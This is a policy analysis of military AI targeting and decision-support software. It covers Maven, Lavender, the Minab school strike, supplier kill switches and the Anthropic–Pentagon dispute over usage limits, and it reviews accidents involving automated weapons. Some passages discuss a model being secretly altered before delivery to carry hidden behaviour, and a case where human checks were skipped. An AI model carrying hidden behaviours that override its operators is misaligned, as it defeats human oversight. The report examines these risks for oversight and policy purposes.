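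*Beyond Targeting*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that decision-support software could bring other military processes the kind of gains that the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps achieved in directing its fires, with less manpower and without losing quality or human judgement. One candidate is the 72-hour cycle for planning daily air sorties.

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that early American experiments with AI in Somalia reduced harm to civilians, which increased after the AI was introduced. The United States also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, so the effect of the software is hard to separate from that of the rules, which is another reason to log changes to both.

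### NATO's version

NATO bought its own version, Maven Smart System NATO, from Palantir in March 2025. The NATO Communications and Information Agency bought it for Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's operations. The purchase was completed six months after the requirement was set out, and NATO described it as one of the fastest in its history.

In an alliance, the software's target categories can easily differ from those the commander is authorized to attack. Under NATO's targeting doctrine, the North Atlantic Council approves the broad sets of targets that a campaign may attack. If a technician added "fuel depots" to the software's categories, depots would start to appear on the same screen as permitted targets, but the change would not authorize attacks on them. The council has no similar role in setting thresholds, so a NATO headquarters could presumably carry out request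 6 without asking the member governments.

National caveats also make it harder to set a single threshold for allies. One ally's rules may require it to recheck a nomination that another would accept, so a shared threshold has to satisfy the stricter ally. Because nations withhold some intelligence from each other, a score may combine four sources in one headquarters but only two in another, where the same number would reflect weaker evidence.

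### Changed settings in Gaza

The most detailed published account of changing thresholds concerns Israel. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call published interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers about a system called Lavender. The officers said it scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants, and that at one stage it had marked about 37,000 people as suspects.

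The officers said that before the war, the army had allowed attacks on people in their homes only when the target was a senior commander. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, they said, it allowed such attacks on all members of Hamas's military wing, whatever their rank. The army had far too few analysts to check so many people by hand, so the wider category created the demand for automation. One officer said that the number of targets kept changing with the threshold the army set. When the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the system began to pick out police officers and civil defence workers.

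According to the same report, the army checked a sample of several hundred names early in the war, found about 90 per cent of them correct, and then allowed officers to rely on the list. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. If the 90 per cent figure held for all 37,000 names, about 3,700 people would have been on the list by mistake. The figure would hold only for the score and definition in use when the army took the sample, so the army would have needed a new sample after changing either one.

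The Israeli army rejected this description, saying it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether a person is one. It called the system a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said analysts must examine each target independently to make sure it meets the definitions in international law and army directives.

These accounts disagree about what the software does and how carefully people checked its output. An army can require independent examination while officers under pressure skip it. Just Security cites reporting that operators often treated Lavender's recommendations as if they were human decisions. Dated records of each threshold, each definition and the time officers spent on each name would settle much of the disagreement, but the army has not published them.

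### Iran and the Minab school

American forces used AI extensively in Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Admiral Brad Cooper, the US commander in the region, said in a video statement carried by Newswav that various AI tools helped his forces sift through data in seconds, but that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot".

According to Just Security, the Pentagon's AI chief stated in a sworn declaration in June that a version of xAI's chatbot Grok had contributed to work in Maven that helped forces send more than 2,000 munitions to 2,000 separate targets within 96 hours. That is an average of about one target every three minutes, but it does not measure the time spent on each, because large staffs can work on many targets at once and may have prepared some years earlier. Forces reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the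 first 24 hours, ten times as many as they could have processed before Maven.

A missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab on the first day. Iranian state media reported that it killed 168 children and 14 adults. In March, the press reported that American investigators had held the United States responsible in their preliminary findings and had pointed to outdated targeting data. The Washington Post (2026) reported that the cause was probably an intelligence error on the target list. The school stood next to a military complex and had once been part of it.

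Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a CNN report from July, cited unnamed sources who said that senior commanders had bypassed warnings that intelligence on potential targets was badly out of date. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency" in the rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The warnings were built into the Pentagon's target-development platform, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

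If these accounts are right, the setting that mattered at Minab was how the platform handled old intelligence, not a recognition threshold. Someone had decided that the platform would warn users about old intelligence but let them continue. It could instead have blocked any target whose intelligence was older than a fixed limit until an analyst had looked at a new image. Commanders would then have had fewer targets on the first day, and they would have had to ask someone to lift the block, which would have left a record of who agreed.

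It is much less clear whether AI helped put the school on the list. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that investigators had examined whether AI models or other data-processing programs were to blame. It said that Anthropic's model Claude worked with Maven to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets. Planners had added hundreds of locations to the potential target lists in the weeks before the war, but Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* found it unclear whether the school was one of them. The site could equally have come from a file that people had compiled years earlier. In that case, the software may only have moved an old mistake through the process faster.

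Members of Congress asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school and whether a person had checked the result, according to Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026). Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, which oversees the Pentagon, said he did not know in enough detail whether a person always approved strikes and was "not looking for detail like that", according to NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*.

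Associated Press (2026) reported that, more than 120 days after the strike, the administration had neither directly accepted the blame nor formally released the findings. The investigator, an officer from outside the regional command, had submitted a report in April. A US official told CNN that further investigation was delaying the release because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. CNN's sources said that leaders had not ordered the usual in-depth intelligence review of the strike. The official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace that review.

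Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that relying on outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all the feasible precautions that the law of war requires. That argument applies whether or not AI was involved, because the duty to verify a target is the same whether the target comes from an old list or is nominated by a new model.

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a congressional body, held a hearing on military AI and human rights. Its notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses warned human approval may not be enough to keep people in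 control of decisions made with AI. None of the five represented the Pentagon, so the hearing was better suited to discussing that general risk than to establishing what happened at Minab. In November, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026) were still proposing, in *Questions for Congress*, questions for legislators to ask defence officials about AI in targeting and the protections against civilian harm.

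### Should targeting software get a weapons-style review?

The main argument for extending the directive is that this software influences who dies, which is why CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover it. A broader proposal from the House Armed Services Committee would require guidelines for AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force, including target development and the choice of weapons, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

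Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute told the magazine why the old safeguards may not be enough. In conventional planning, many people with different expertise check one another's work as they go. AI may take the same factors into account, but it is almost impossible to understand how it reached a result. The officer who approves the final list may therefore be the only remaining check on work that many specialists used to do.

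Defenders of the present arrangement reply that people still decide. A defence official told NOTUS that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". The official is right about who is responsible, but the operator may not have enough time to exercise that responsibility. In the example above, a person approves every target at both thresholds, but has less than half as much time per target at the lower threshold.

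The practical objection is more persuasive. Staff may need to adjust a threshold several times a day as the weather changes, a sensor fails or the enemy moves. If three top Pentagon officials had to approve each adjustment, staff would leave a bad setting in place, and they would have to wait before raising a threshold to protect civilians. William Bender, a retired Air Force general who supports oversight by Congress, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that it would be hard to loosen restrictions quickly enough as the technology improved.

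Calling the software a weapon could also add to confusion over terms. Just Security warned in July that people routinely conflate different kinds of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, which can lead to dangerous oversights. A separate rule for targeting software would avoid stretching the definition of a weapon. The Senate committee's draft partly does this, since its requirement for appropriate human judgement covers military AI as well as autonomous weapons, according to Liang. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* also calls for limits in the 2027 defence bill.

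Any rule based on error rates needs careful wording, because very different error rates can describe the same list. According to Just Security, Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would require proof that AI systems for the use of force make no more errors than trained human operators. At the low threshold in request 6, the program wrongly flags only 5 per cent of the other vehicles, but 51 per cent of its nominations are wrong. A supplier would naturally quote the first figure, but the analysts checking the list need the second.

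A sensible compromise is to approve a range of settings in advance. Testers would measure the software at several thresholds, and the owning organisation would set the lowest threshold a headquarters may use, the minimum share of nominations that must be correct, and the minimum time analysts must have for each nomination. Staff could then raise the threshold or make other changes within those limits as often as they liked. If the owner required at least 70 per cent of nominations to be correct, the high threshold would pass and request 6 would need outside approval.

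New target categories should always go outside the headquarters for testing and legal advice, because test results for launchers don't show how well the software recognises fuel trucks or people. Congress had not settled any of this by mid-October 2026. Cooper and Burke (2026) noted in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that the full House had passed its defence bill by then, but the Senate's version had got no further than committee.

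## What a contractor may change, restrict or switch off

A headquarters' list of targets can change even if it keeps the same threshold, because the company that built the program may deliver a new model that scores every vehicle higher. Suppliers can change what a fielded system does in several other ways. In request 7, the maker of the invented munition wants to use its remote link to send fixes and to block uses it considers unsafe. A company that could block a use without asking would have a say in military operations. A dispute over how much say a supplier should have in them reached two federal courts in 2026.

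### How a supplier can change a system

The company is outside the chain of command, so a commander cannot simply give it orders. Its contract determines most of what it may do, and in American procurement only a contracting officer, who has legal power to sign for the government, can change what a contract requires. For the munition, the main routes and possible contract terms are these:

| Route | How it could change the munition | What the contract can require |
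|---|---|---|
| Software update | A fix to the battery code also shortens the search | Notice of every change, and government approval before installation |
| Retrained model | The new version no longer recognises an older radar | A frozen version that stays in use until the government accepts another |
| Built-in refusal | The model will not attack anything near a mapped building | A full list of refusals before delivery, and tests of each |
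| Terms of use | The licence forbids searches outside open desert, though the munition could carry them out | Permitted uses in writing, and continued supply while the parties settle a dispute |
| Remote access | The company sends a new file, or a command that prevents launch | A link that only the government can open |
| Engineers beside the unit | An engineer lowers the recognition score because the commander asks | A list of settings they may touch, a log, and approval from the programme office |

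A government-held copy of the software protects against a company that withdraws its product or goes bankrupt. But the copy is useless if it has to contact the company's server before it will start. The government should therefore test its copy without a connection to the company's network.

A company can also make a system worse by doing nothing. If the enemy introduces new decoys and only the maker can retrain a munition's recognition model, the munition will become less reliable once the maker stops work. To have another company retrain the model, the government needs the training data, the training code, and permission to share both. Under long-standing Pentagon rules, the government generally gets broad rights to software it has paid to develop, but it usually takes commercial software on the company's standard licence unless it negotiates more. The most advanced AI models, which the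 government most wants, are commercial products, so it may have the fewest rights to them.

Built-in refusals can cause problems even when nobody intends them to. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Anthropic's model Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the government and other companies to fix this, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A contract allowing every lawful use would not have prevented the problem, because permission to use a model for a task does not ensure that the model will do it. The buyer has to test the model on its intended tasks.

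### The ban on kill switches

In section 2(c) of its June memorandum, the White House told national security agencies to make sure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary is able to do certain things to an AI system on which forces depend for their missions:

- prevent its use
- disable or degrade it
- materially modify it without the federal government's knowledge and approval

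As written, the sentence applies the approval condition only to modification, so a company must never be able to disable a system, even with officials' consent. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) gives a looser rule: no entity can disable, degrade or modify such a system "without prior approval". It also omits the word "materially". The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* likewise applies the condition to all three actions, and sums up the demand as no "kill switches".

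The difference would matter if the enemy captured a munition. The fact sheet's version would let the maker erase the software remotely once an official had agreed. The memorandum says the maker must not have that ability, so the government would have to hold the erase command, which would also satisfy the fact sheet's version.

The memorandum defines terms such as "controllability" but not "materially". A material change presumably includes a new class of target but not a new colour for a map symbol. An update that keeps the same targets but delays the munition's response to an abort command by a second is harder to classify. A contract can avoid the argument by requiring notice of every change and letting the government decide which are minor.

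The White House also did not name the official who must know about a change and approve it. If a company engineer told an air base technician about a new setting and the technician agreed to it, the company could claim that the government knew and approved. The programme manager would be a better choice for ordinary changes, because the programme office tracks versions and arranges tests. A contracting officer can bind the government but may know little about recognition models. The contract should name the post that approves changes, and changes beyond the munition's approved use would still need senior review.

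Section 3(b) requires agency heads to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policies in section 2. This includes subcontractors, so it could affect a company that supplies only the munition's recognition model. An agency can terminate for default, which treats the company as having broken the contract, or for convenience, which requires no fault but usually means paying for work already done.

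Agencies may grant waivers of up to a year when national security requires the relationship, such as for urgent operations or testing. The agency head must report each waiver in writing to two White House advisers within 30 days and cannot delegate the task. The memorandum does not specify whether an agency may renew a waiver.

Section 2 mostly sets rules for agencies, so it is unclear what a company has to do to lose its contracts. A supplier that secretly altered its models several times would surely lose them. A supplier that openly insists on a limit in its licence is a harder case, since the licence gives it no technical means of preventing use. Breaking Defense understood the memorandum to require termination for any company that tries to restrict how the government uses its AI. It also reported that the waiver could cover Claude Mythos, an advanced Anthropic model that the National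 Security Agency was using.

### Anthropic's two limits

The best-documented dispute over such limits is between Anthropic and the Pentagon. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for defence work always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. With those limits in place, the Pentagon gave the company a top-secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

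That autumn, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, officials told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of them but kept two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that training and testing had not shown Claude to be safe for either of the uses those two restrictions covered. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

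Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or subvert government systems. He also warned that he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which can compel a company to supply the government. The judge later observed that the threat to use the Act treated Anthropic as essential to national security, while the threatened designation treated it as a danger.

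Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, a ban that government lawyers later conceded had no legal basis. He signed the formal designation on 3 March.

### Whether Anthropic could alter or disable Claude

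Officials first argued that Anthropic might interfere during a war. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote on 2 March that the company could disable Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". Anthropic's head of public sector described the actual arrangement in a court declaration, and the government did not dispute it:

- Anthropic delivers the model to the Pentagon or its main contractor, and afterwards cannot access it, alter it or shut it down.
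- The company cannot see what users ask the model.
- A deployed model does not change. A new version is a separate model, which replaces the old one only after the Pentagon and outside cloud providers have tested it.

Claude Gov, the national security version of Claude, has a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but the monitor cannot intervene and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The two limits therefore existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no direct way to check whether the Pentagon was respecting them.

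The government's lawyers then concentrated on future versions, arguing that Anthropic might secretly alter a model before delivery so that it followed the company's moral and policy views instead of the Pentagon's instructions. This is a more plausible worry than a remote shutdown, because testers cannot try every prompt and a hidden behaviour might appear only in rare circumstances. But it applies to every company that supplies AI models. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its case depended on whether it trusted the company.

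Michael's memo cited Anthropic's insistence on its terms of use and its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as reasons for distrust. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California concluded that this public criticism was the main reason for the designation. Michael also said that Anthropic's leaders told him at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. He said, too, that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use, and the judge found no evidence that Anthropic had tried to stop it.

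The telephone call is the most serious of these points. Anthropic may have meant it as a concession, but a commander would have had to wait for a company's answer during an operation. If a contract allows exceptions at all, the parties should agree on them beforehand.

### Two laws, two rulings

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, as Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court in Washington. The company challenged one designation there and the other in California. The California case involves section 3252 of Title 10, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system.

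On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She held that the law covers covert acts or hacks, not open disagreement over contract terms. She also found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism without first giving it a chance to respond. Pentagon rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time. Lin stressed that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

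The Washington court considered section 4713 of Title 41, which includes the phrase "otherwise manipulate". In April it refused to suspend the designation while it heard the case (order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). On 25 September it ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing functions the department considered authorised and necessary (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

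The majority decided that "manipulate" does not imply bad intent, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court. The majority considered the company's conduct rather than its motives. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had written the law against "nefarious actors" who use deception. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor would count as a risk if it were willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon finds unreasonable.

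If the munition's maker hid a refusal in its software, either law would probably apply. If it openly insisted on a licence that allowed use only in open desert, Lin's reading of section 3252 would protect it from designation under that section. The appeals court's reading of section 4713 would give it much less protection, especially if the maker could build that limit into the next version.

After Lin's ruling, Michael posted that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*. The September decision lets the Pentagon continue removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work. It did not revive the wider measures that Lin had found unlawful, such as banning contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the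 case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court does not appear to have answered by early December 2026.

### Who should set the limits?

Elected governments should control their own weapons mainly because voters can remove a president and Congress can question a defense secretary, but neither can dismiss the head of a private company. After the April order, Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in a post that "military authority and operational control" belong to the president and the department (quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*).

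There is also a practical argument against letting suppliers restrict how their products are used. A large system may contain products from ten suppliers. If each had its own list of forbidden uses, a commander would have to check every operation against ten licences. The suppliers would also be judging operations whose details they usually cannot see.

A maker may know better than its customer where the product fails. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic's proposals came from understanding "how these particular models behave", including how they fail, and not from second-guessing military expertise. A company that sold a model for choosing targets, expecting it to choose wrong ones, would share the moral responsibility for the deaths. It can decline to sell without having any control over the weapon. Anthropic's lawyer argued that the government can simply not buy a model that doesn't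 meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

The argument from reliability supports Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons better than its limit on mass surveillance. Tests can show whether Claude chooses targets reliably enough, and the officials who approve autonomous weapons should want to see the maker's evidence. Anthropic's objection to mass surveillance was also partly technical, because it feared that Claude might collect more information about Americans than a user intended. But the company also argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. That is an argument about what the law should allow, which Congress should decide, although Anthropic may still decline to take part.

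Declining to buy a product is much easier than removing one already in use. In March the Pentagon gave its organisations 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from their systems. A company that refuses a use before signing gives the buyer time to look elsewhere, but one that withdraws during a war could leave a unit without a system it relies on. Companies should therefore state their limits before the sale and, if they later want to withdraw, give the buyer enough notice to replace the system. The White House has ordered agencies to bring in the most advanced models from several vendors, which would make a refusal or withdrawal less damaging.

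### Clauses on permitted uses and model changes

In his January AI strategy memo, Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" provision, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. A supplier that accepts the provision can no longer use its licence to forbid a lawful use.

The clause does not widen a weapon's approved use, so the munition would still need senior approval even for a lawful search at the edge of a town. A right to use a model also does not determine how the model may change, so the contract needs separate terms on notice of new versions, support for old ones, and access to training data.

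Section 2(c) of the memorandum is the main policy on changes. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* describes contract clauses as mandatory for agencies, but the memorandum also allows "other means". Technical measures can give better protection, because a company that cannot send commands to a munition cannot disable it remotely. If a company disables a munition in breach of a clause, the government can seek damages, but the unit has still lost its weapon.

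The contract could define a change to the munition as any difference in the files it loads. It could require the maker to give 30 days' notice of an ordinary change, report a dangerous fault immediately, support each accepted version for two years, and deliver a working copy with everything needed to run it. These periods are only examples, but the contract should set specific ones, because the two sides would otherwise argue in an emergency about what "reasonable notice" means.

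### Request 7: let the contractor update or restrict the munition remotely

When a contractor asks to fix a munition and to block one of its uses in the same request, the two changes need different answers. The fix is meant to help the munition do its approved task, while the block removes a use that the armed forces might want.

| | Update | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| What the company may do by itself | Build the fix and send it to the programme office | Warn the government and explain its reasons |
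| Who decides | The programme office, after tests and a legal review | The owning organisation for all munitions, or a commander for a particular mission |
| Who puts it into effect | Government technicians | Government technicians, or the commander by an order |
| If the government says no | The old version stays in use | The use stays available within the approved limits |

Updates can go ahead if the company cannot install anything by itself. One way to ensure this is to require two digital signatures. The company signs the file to show that it is genuine, and the programme office signs it after the release decision. The munition accepts only files with both signatures. Testers also have to look for other ways to install a file, such as a maintenance mode that skips the signature check.

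The government should refuse the restriction, because under section 2(c) the company must not have the power to prevent use, however good its reasons. If the company believes the munition is unsafe near houses, it should tell the owning organisation, which could then have the software reject any box that contains a mapped house. That change would need testing like any other modification, because an outdated map might block a search of empty desert.

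The company may keep limits that were already in the accepted version. If the munition left the factory with a 40-minute cut-off that the government had tested, leaving it there is not a restriction by the company, but using the link to shorten it to 20 minutes would be.

An urgent fault is the best argument for letting the company act alone. Suppose it discovers that the munition stops responding to abort commands once its battery falls below 20 per cent. The company could remotely block every launch within minutes, but it would not know whether this would leave a unit without protection while enemy radars were guiding missiles at its aircraft.

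A company that finds a fault in a system already in service should call a duty officer at the programme office, who can warn every unit at once. If a search drone develops a fault when its battery falls to 20 per cent, which takes 30 minutes, commanders could limit searches to 25 minutes until a fix arrives, or stop launching altogether. The contract should require the company to report such faults at any hour, and the programme office needs staff on duty day and night to take the calls.

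The link can stay if it is closed by default and the unit opens it only to receive approved files or send fault reports. The ban in section 2(c) covers both adversaries and companies, and an enemy who broke into the company's network would gain any control over the munitions that the company had kept.

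## How changes go wrong between operators, commanders and engineers

When the maker of the invented munition calls the duty officer about its battery fault, it can pass on only part of what a unit needs to know. Its engineers know that the abort command fails below 20 per cent charge, but not that a friendly patrol will cross the search area at about the time the battery runs down. Accidents with automated weapons often start when each person does a reasonable job but nobody has all the facts.

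### What each person knows

The commander knows the mission's purpose, where friendly troops are and how much risk the operation justifies, but usually can't predict how the software will respond to an order. The operator sees a box, a clock and some symbols on a screen that seldom explains why the recognition model scored an object highly. The engineer knows the code and its assumptions, but may never learn where the weapon is going, often because the mission is secret.

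Suppose an engineer has to decide what the munition's control station displays when part of a map is missing. On the test range the gaps are always empty sand, so the engineer displays them as open ground. Months later a commander orders a search well away from any houses. The operator draws the search box over what looks like open ground but is a gap in the map containing a village. The order was clear, the operator followed it, and the software worked as the engineer intended.

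*Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) traces this division of knowledge to how armed forces buy software. Under the traditional "waterfall" method, officials write the requirements, a contractor builds to them, and the troops try the result near the end, when it is too late to change the basic design. Ding finds this pattern behind the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and two naval accidents. He contrasts these cases with the US Air Force's planning software for the 2021 Kabul airlift. When the number of flights overloaded the software, the engineers made several fixes within 12 hours because they were in touch with the users and could test each change on a separate copy first.

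The article's four cases are all American, and the successful one involved scheduling aircraft, where mistakes have different consequences than they do in firing missiles. The article is therefore good evidence for involving users early, but weaker evidence that fast updates are safe for weapons.

### Patriot, 2003

Early on 23 March 2003, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the classification criteria were very broad because they covered such missiles worldwide, not just those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado met these criteria as it began its descent. The ministry did not name the people who chose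 the criteria.

The battery's crew had little chance of noticing the mistake. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could not see the wider air picture. They also lacked the codes for one mode of identification friend or foe (IFF), a system that sends a radio query to an aircraft and waits for a coded reply. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure, that the cockpit did not show. If the fault disabled every mode, the missing codes would have made no difference, but the inquiry still counted them as a contributory factor. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they followed their rules of engagement.

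This accident therefore resulted largely from problems with settings, equipment and training. The British commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure and a check with a controller after every take-off.

The American response to the Tornado's loss created a new risk of unintended firing. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot for decades, reports that commanders had batteries keep their launchers on standby so that the system could stay in automatic mode without firing. In early April, radar interference produced a false missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters, intending only to prepare, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Its missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

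The workaround had turned a routine order about readiness into an order to fire. The tactical director either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. An Army board recommended a reprimand, which Hawley thought unwarranted because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The Air Force then stopped Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. The Army added checks on engagement decisions and began teaching crews to question the system's classifications.

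The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, concluded that Patriot's largely automatic procedure suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for the 2003 Iraq war, in which the batteries engaged only nine enemy missiles amid some 41,000 coalition flights. The board estimated that the batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. With two million observations, an error rate of one in a million would produce two shootdowns on average. The board wanted operators to have more control. It was also "puzzled" that nobody had fixed the military's identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which had performed badly in many exercises.

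An Army Research Laboratory team that reviewed the Patriot missile system found fault with both its developers and its crews. According to *Not by widgets alone* in Armed Forces Journal, one of the team's two themes was "undisciplined automation" during Patriot's development. The general who requested the review had been worried about crews' unwarranted trust in the system.

### The cruiser *Gettysburg*, 2024

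On 22 December 2024 the crew of the *Gettysburg*, a cruiser with the Aegis combat system, mistook US Navy jets returning to the carrier *Harry S. Truman* for enemy missiles. They shot down one jet, whose two crew members ejected safely, and fired a second missile that narrowly missed another jet.

The state of the equipment had changed, but public accounts do not suggest that anyone had just changed a setting. The ship's IFF kept failing in several ways, and the crew had not properly reported the failures up the chain of command, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The Washington Times (2025) reported that a new watch took over while the jets were returning and did not know about the fault. The data link that shares aircraft positions had also been down for about three hours that evening, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of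 chaos* (2025). The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group.

Software faults were partly to blame. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet, and the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis faults since the shootdown. But investigators judged that the captain's decision to fire was wrong given the information he had. The officer in charge of the battle watch also gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement, a delay that the software faults do not explain.

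The captain lost his command in January 2025, and the Navy began 15 training initiatives as well as fixing the software. The fleet commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk from poor equipment and limited proficiency. The Navy's public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the shootdown to a lack of joint training, backup and cohesion, and leaves out the software. An officer who read only the summary might think a better-trained crew with the same software would be safe.

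The same summary includes an accident that appears to involve human error alone. In February 2025 the *Truman* collided with a merchant ship because its bridge team failed to steer safely past it. The Navy reported no fault in the carrier's equipment or software.

### Drone-boat tests, 2025

The US Navy's drone boat failures in 2025 happened in tests, and much less is public about them. In July, off California, a software fault stalled one boat and another hit it at speed. Video shows the second boat riding up over the drifting one, according to The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025). Weeks earlier, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it, throwing that boat's captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention.

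A Reuters report carried by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn cited one unnamed person who attributed both incidents to a combination of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and separate autonomy software. If that is right, knowledge was divided among the engineers as well as between engineers and users, because one company may understand the boat while another understands the software that steers it. The reports do not identify who sent which command or what the operators believed the boats would do. The Navy and the boats' makers declined to comment.

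The Pentagon then paused a $20 million autonomy software contract with the defence company L3Harris, according to AL24 News' *US Navy Halts $20 Million Autonomy Software Deal with L3Harris*. The pause does not prove that L3Harris caused either accident.

### Warning signs

An emergency setting can easily outlast the emergency. According to Hawley, restrictions like those the Air Force placed on Patriot in 2003 were still in force in 2017, although crews often have too little time to ask permission before a ballistic missile lands. The restrictions may have been wise, but a setting needs review if nobody can name the date or condition that would end it. A leftover setting is harder to notice when the control station saves the last crew's values as the next crew's defaults.

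Updates are risky when crews keep the habits they learned on the old version. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* recommends telling existing users clearly when an upgrade changes the design they know. Attending training is not enough, since crews can complete it without meeting the performance objectives, as happened before one later Patriot upgrade. Hawley reports that mistakes like those of 2003 kept occurring in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events departed from the script. A commander should therefore ask how crews performed in situations they had not rehearsed.

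A workaround may be a sign that the design is wrong. The captain of the destroyer *John S. McCain* had grown used to running its navigation system in backup mode, partly because he could not understand some of its automatic functions. Ding reports that two other captains had advised him to do so. Backup mode removed safeguards and let sailors at different stations take control of the steering. In August 2017 the captain switched to backup mode about an hour before the ship turned into the path of a tanker, and ten sailors died. Crews on other ships regularly disabled the system's touch screens to avoid accidental turns. When several crews invent ways around the same feature, someone needs to tell the engineers. The Navy surveyed its crews only after the collision, and then decided to bring back physical throttles.

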